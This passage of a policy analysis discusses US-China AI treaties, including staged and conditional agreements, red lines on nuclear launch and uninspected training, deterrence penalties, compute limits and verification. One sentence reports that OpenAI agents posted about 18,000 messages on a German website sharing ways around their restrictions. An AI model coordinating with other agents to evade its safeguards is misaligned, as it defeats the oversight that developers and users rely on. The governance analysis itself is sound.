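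In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would also begin research on verification. Next, they would tell each other about their most important AI systems every year and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test inspections before putting the full treaty into effect. Scher and colleagues call this path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They say each stage would reinforce the next, but their explanation for why governments might accept a halt is that leaders would understand the danger. That understanding could grow with or without the earlier stages.

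A conditional treaty would let governments sign strict terms now and apply them later. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME that countries promise to halt unsafe training "once we get too close to loss of control". It wanted the rules in place beforehand because a technical breakthrough might leave only a few months to act. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a posted version of the article, argues that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would have an interest in checking one another.

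*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, would audit every model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to pause its development. Until a treaty is agreed, governments could require security audits of AI companies, reports from cloud computing providers and incident reports. The paper says these measures would "lay the groundwork" for a treaty.

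As with Susskind's conditional protocols, each government could still break its promise once the condition was met. That condition is also harder to define than a rise in global temperature. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI, so a government that wanted to keep training could plausibly dispute the results.

### Two sample red lines

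Governments have little to gain from letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. A leader would give up control of the most dangerous decision a government can make, and might save a few minutes. The temptation is probably greatest for a country that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to ensure retaliation in that case, although the system apparently left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

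Outsiders would learn almost nothing about a government's intentions from its compliance with this red line. Even an aggressive government would want to keep the decision for itself, and outsiders could not see whether it had. Because governments already have this reason to comply, the rule needs hardly any penalty.

The managerial school could still see room to develop a rule that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because the word "decide" is ambiguous. Governments could agree that no AI assessment may be the only evidence of an attack, or that a person must have a minimum time to examine a warning. These rules would be deeper, since armed forces want faster warnings. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that humans alone must decide to use nuclear weapons, but he also called the possible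 integration of AI with nuclear command and communications "a recipe for catastrophe". A ban on that integration would go much further than the rule on human decisions. The enforcement school would expect governments to accept that rule and resist the ban, however long they had complied with the rule.

Governments would be strongly tempted to break the second red line, against training above an agreed capability level without inspection. A government that evaded inspection could gain a commercial and military lead while its rivals waited for inspectors. Even honest governments would risk exposing secrets to the inspectors. Accepting inspections would therefore reveal a lot about a government's intentions, but only if inspectors could find undeclared sites. Otherwise, a government could let inspectors into its known data centres and train its best model somewhere else.

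Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so most proposals use computing power as a rough guide to which models need attention. A computing limit makes a breach easier to define, but a breach could happen very quickly. If each H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, while 16 chips would need about two years. The draft's dispute procedure gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A large data centre could break the rule before its government had to answer, so inspectors would have to monitor such sites continuously.

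The table uses invented numbers to compare the penalties these red lines would need. It assumes that a government keeps what it gained from a breach even if others detect the breach. The penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must then be at least as large as the gain.

| Red line | Gain from a breach | Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | 1 | 5% | 20 |
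| No uninspected training, with inspectors only at declared sites | 100 | 25% | 400 |
| No uninspected training, with nearly all large chip clusters located | 100 | 80% | 125 |

If inspectors could stop a forbidden run before it finished, the cheater would also lose the gain, and the penalty in the last row could fall from 125 to 25. Fast detection may therefore matter as much as a severe penalty.

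Deterrence would be hardest if a secret model gave its owner a decisive advantage. The usual threat in repeated games is to stop cooperating later, but this would not worry a government that expected to dominate its rivals by then. To address this, Scher and colleagues' draft starts with penalties such as sanctions and visa bans, but as a last resort it allows members to sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. The other members would agree not to treat such attacks as aggression.

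The precedents Scher and colleagues cite include the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, in which strong states attacked weaker ones without nuclear weapons. The United States and China could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so each might doubt that the other would carry out the threat. The researchers also mention that North Korea kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

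They describe a more credible alternative, although their draft does not require it. Manufacturers could build chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If one country broke the rules or left the treaty, the others could withhold approval. Like the separate ballast tanks on oil tankers, such chips would prevent many violations, so governments would not have to punish them afterwards. But both countries would have to trust the approval mechanism, and China would have to accept that a rival could switch off part of its economy.

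Many breaches might also be unintentional. A company could misjudge how capable a model would become, or a government could lack staff who understand the rules. The managerial remedies would suit those cases, but not one in which a government had decided to build a model in secret.

Going directly from the nuclear red line to the training one would be a very big jump, and players in Ye and colleagues' experiment often failed when the stakes rose that suddenly. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) suggests an intermediate step. Because neither country would agree to give up its AI capabilities, it proposes that they first agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and on what to do when an autonomous system acts without orders. This proposal overlaps with the first stage of the MIRI path. It could have some depth, since both countries might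 want to use AI for cyberattacks in a war, and victims could sometimes identify the attacker. Another intermediate step would be advance notice of large training runs. This would reveal some plans to a rival, and satellites could help check it because large data centres are visible from space.

### What may be different about AI

AI may change too much in the years a regime normally takes to deepen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach the same capability. If that continued, a limit on computation left unchanged for three years would allow models that needed 27 times as much computation when the limit was set. Over six years, about as long as the acid rain regime took to reach its first limits, the factor would be 729.

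Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of average progress.

The gain from breaking an AI agreement may rise over time. Substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals made it cheaper to comply with strict limits, but AI is likely to become more valuable to armies and companies as it improves. The more other countries hold back, the larger the lead a cheater could gain. If the value of a secret training run doubled every year, a penalty initially twice as large as needed to deter one would be too small after a year.

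Some developments could reduce that gain. The MIRI draft deliberately allows systems built for a specific purpose, such as driving cars, and these might provide much of the income that companies now expect from general models. Better safety methods might also let governments permit some training that they would otherwise have to ban. But a company that sells general models or chips has less reason to support limits than a chemical company had once it could sell a substitute. According to The Express Tribune, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for slower AI development in September 2026, whereas the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to move at full speed. A company that wants a slowdown today could change its mind if it fell behind.

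The best argument for an early start is that verification methods take years to develop. Scholefield and colleagues say more research is needed on methods built into chips that could reveal a chip's location or how it is being used. Governments might also have to replace or modify chips already in use. Each side will want to examine these tools itself, because it will not trust a device that only its rival has tested. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly measured nuclear tests in 1988 for the same reason.

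This argument supports joint technical work more than a declaration of principles. The technical work is also urgent, because the number of unmonitored chips keeps growing. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may build secret data centres once they understand how much AI matters to their security. Two countries that spent five years discussing principles could end up trusting each other more but facing a much harder inspection problem. They would do better to start counting chips early, even if they could not yet agree on a limit.

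A serious incident could change incentives much faster than talks could. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents partly because people may act only after seeing concrete harm. There have already been warnings. Khalid describes how, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German website, sharing ways around their restrictions. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but not on any limits.

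A worse incident might lead governments to limit AI, or it might lead them to develop it faster. If AI disabled a country's power grid, its rivals would see both how dangerous the technology was and how useful it could be as a weapon. After the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan, the Soviet Union sped up its own nuclear programme. An accident that frightened every government equally would probably help cooperation more than an attack that benefited one of them.

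Preparing early could help even if it changed nobody's mind. Scher and colleagues say that leaders will need measures ready for rapid adoption once they decide to act. Negotiators already had an unfinished protocol on CFCs when scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. With a draft text, trained inspectors and tested equipment, governments could act on a shock while the public was still paying attention. But a shallow treaty is only one way to prepare, and researchers have already drafted several agreements without one in place.

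### Designs that leave room to deepen

Regular reviews are the easiest of these features to agree on. The MIRI draft calls for a conference every three years but suggests that this may be too slow. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would have members meet at least once a year to reconsider the compute limit, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Other researchers propose revising it every couple of months.

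The Paris climate agreement shows why a review may achieve little, since governments can meet on schedule and still leave their commitments almost unchanged. AI negotiators could make stricter terms take effect by default, as the Montreal Protocol did with its 50 per cent cut. For example, the limit on training could fall by two-thirds every year unless members voted to leave it unchanged. A cut of that size would roughly offset estimated progress in AI methods.

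But the rule would soon cover much smaller computers. After ten years, a limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 could reach in less than five hours. Inspectors could not watch every computer that powerful. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, but those restrictions would be harder to verify and probably even less popular. A falling limit might give governments several more years, but it could not contain the risk indefinitely by itself.

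Members would save time between reviews if they could change the limits without a new treaty. In the MIRI draft, a technical body could revise the thresholds unless an executive council objected. The council, which would begin with only the United States and China, could also by consensus amend the treaty for everyone. Governments may refuse to sign such an open-ended commitment, and smaller countries would have little influence over it. Supporters can reply that the United States accepted majority decisions of this kind in the Montreal Protocol, although much less was at stake. Negotiators could reassure governments by agreeing in advance on a formula or range for future changes.

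A right to withdraw might reassure governments, but MIRI's draft treaty makes withdrawal very difficult. A country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would stop governments from using the treaty to delay their rivals and then leaving. It would also make the initial agreement almost as hard to get signed as a permanent ban.

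Inspection trials would require a smaller commitment. The American and British AI safety institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Scholefield and colleagues take this as evidence that outside audits and information sharing can work. However, those governments are close allies. China and the United States would worry that inspectors were spies, and either could comply during a trial and cheat later when more was at stake.

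A trial can still show whether the inspection methods work, even if it cannot prove that a government is honest. Each country could run a harmless but forbidden type of training on a few chips in a test facility and see whether the other's inspectors noticed. If inspectors found eight out of ten such runs, negotiators could roughly estimate the chance of detection at known sites, and from that how large the penalty for a violation needed to be. They would have to test separately how well inspectors could find hidden sites. Governments could do this before agreeing on any limit, and the results would be useful even if the talks then failed.

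Sequential admission faces an unusual problem in AI because the United States and China make the most powerful models and neither has asked for a binding limit. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the landmine ban to show that middle powers can make treaties without the largest military powers. But the middle powers that joined that ban had mines of their own to give up, whereas a promise by countries that train no leading models would restrain none of the leading developers. The MIRI draft therefore begins with the United States and China. MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, or longer if they also enforced it abroad.

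Middle powers have some influence as customers. According to allAfrica, President Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for access to markets. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by 23 November, so its membership had grown in the two weeks since it began. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to buy a model only if they can cut it off in an emergency.

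Such conditions could give companies a reason to accept testing, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave countries a reason to join. They would work best if the European Union took part, because few companies would give up a market of that size. But the Paris Call's principles are so undemanding that companies could accept them without changing much. Stricter conditions might lead the United States to retaliate, and they would not apply to a secret military model that nobody planned to sell. Middle powers could probably use their markets to strengthen the testing of commercial AI, but they would still need the United States and China to agree to a limit on training.
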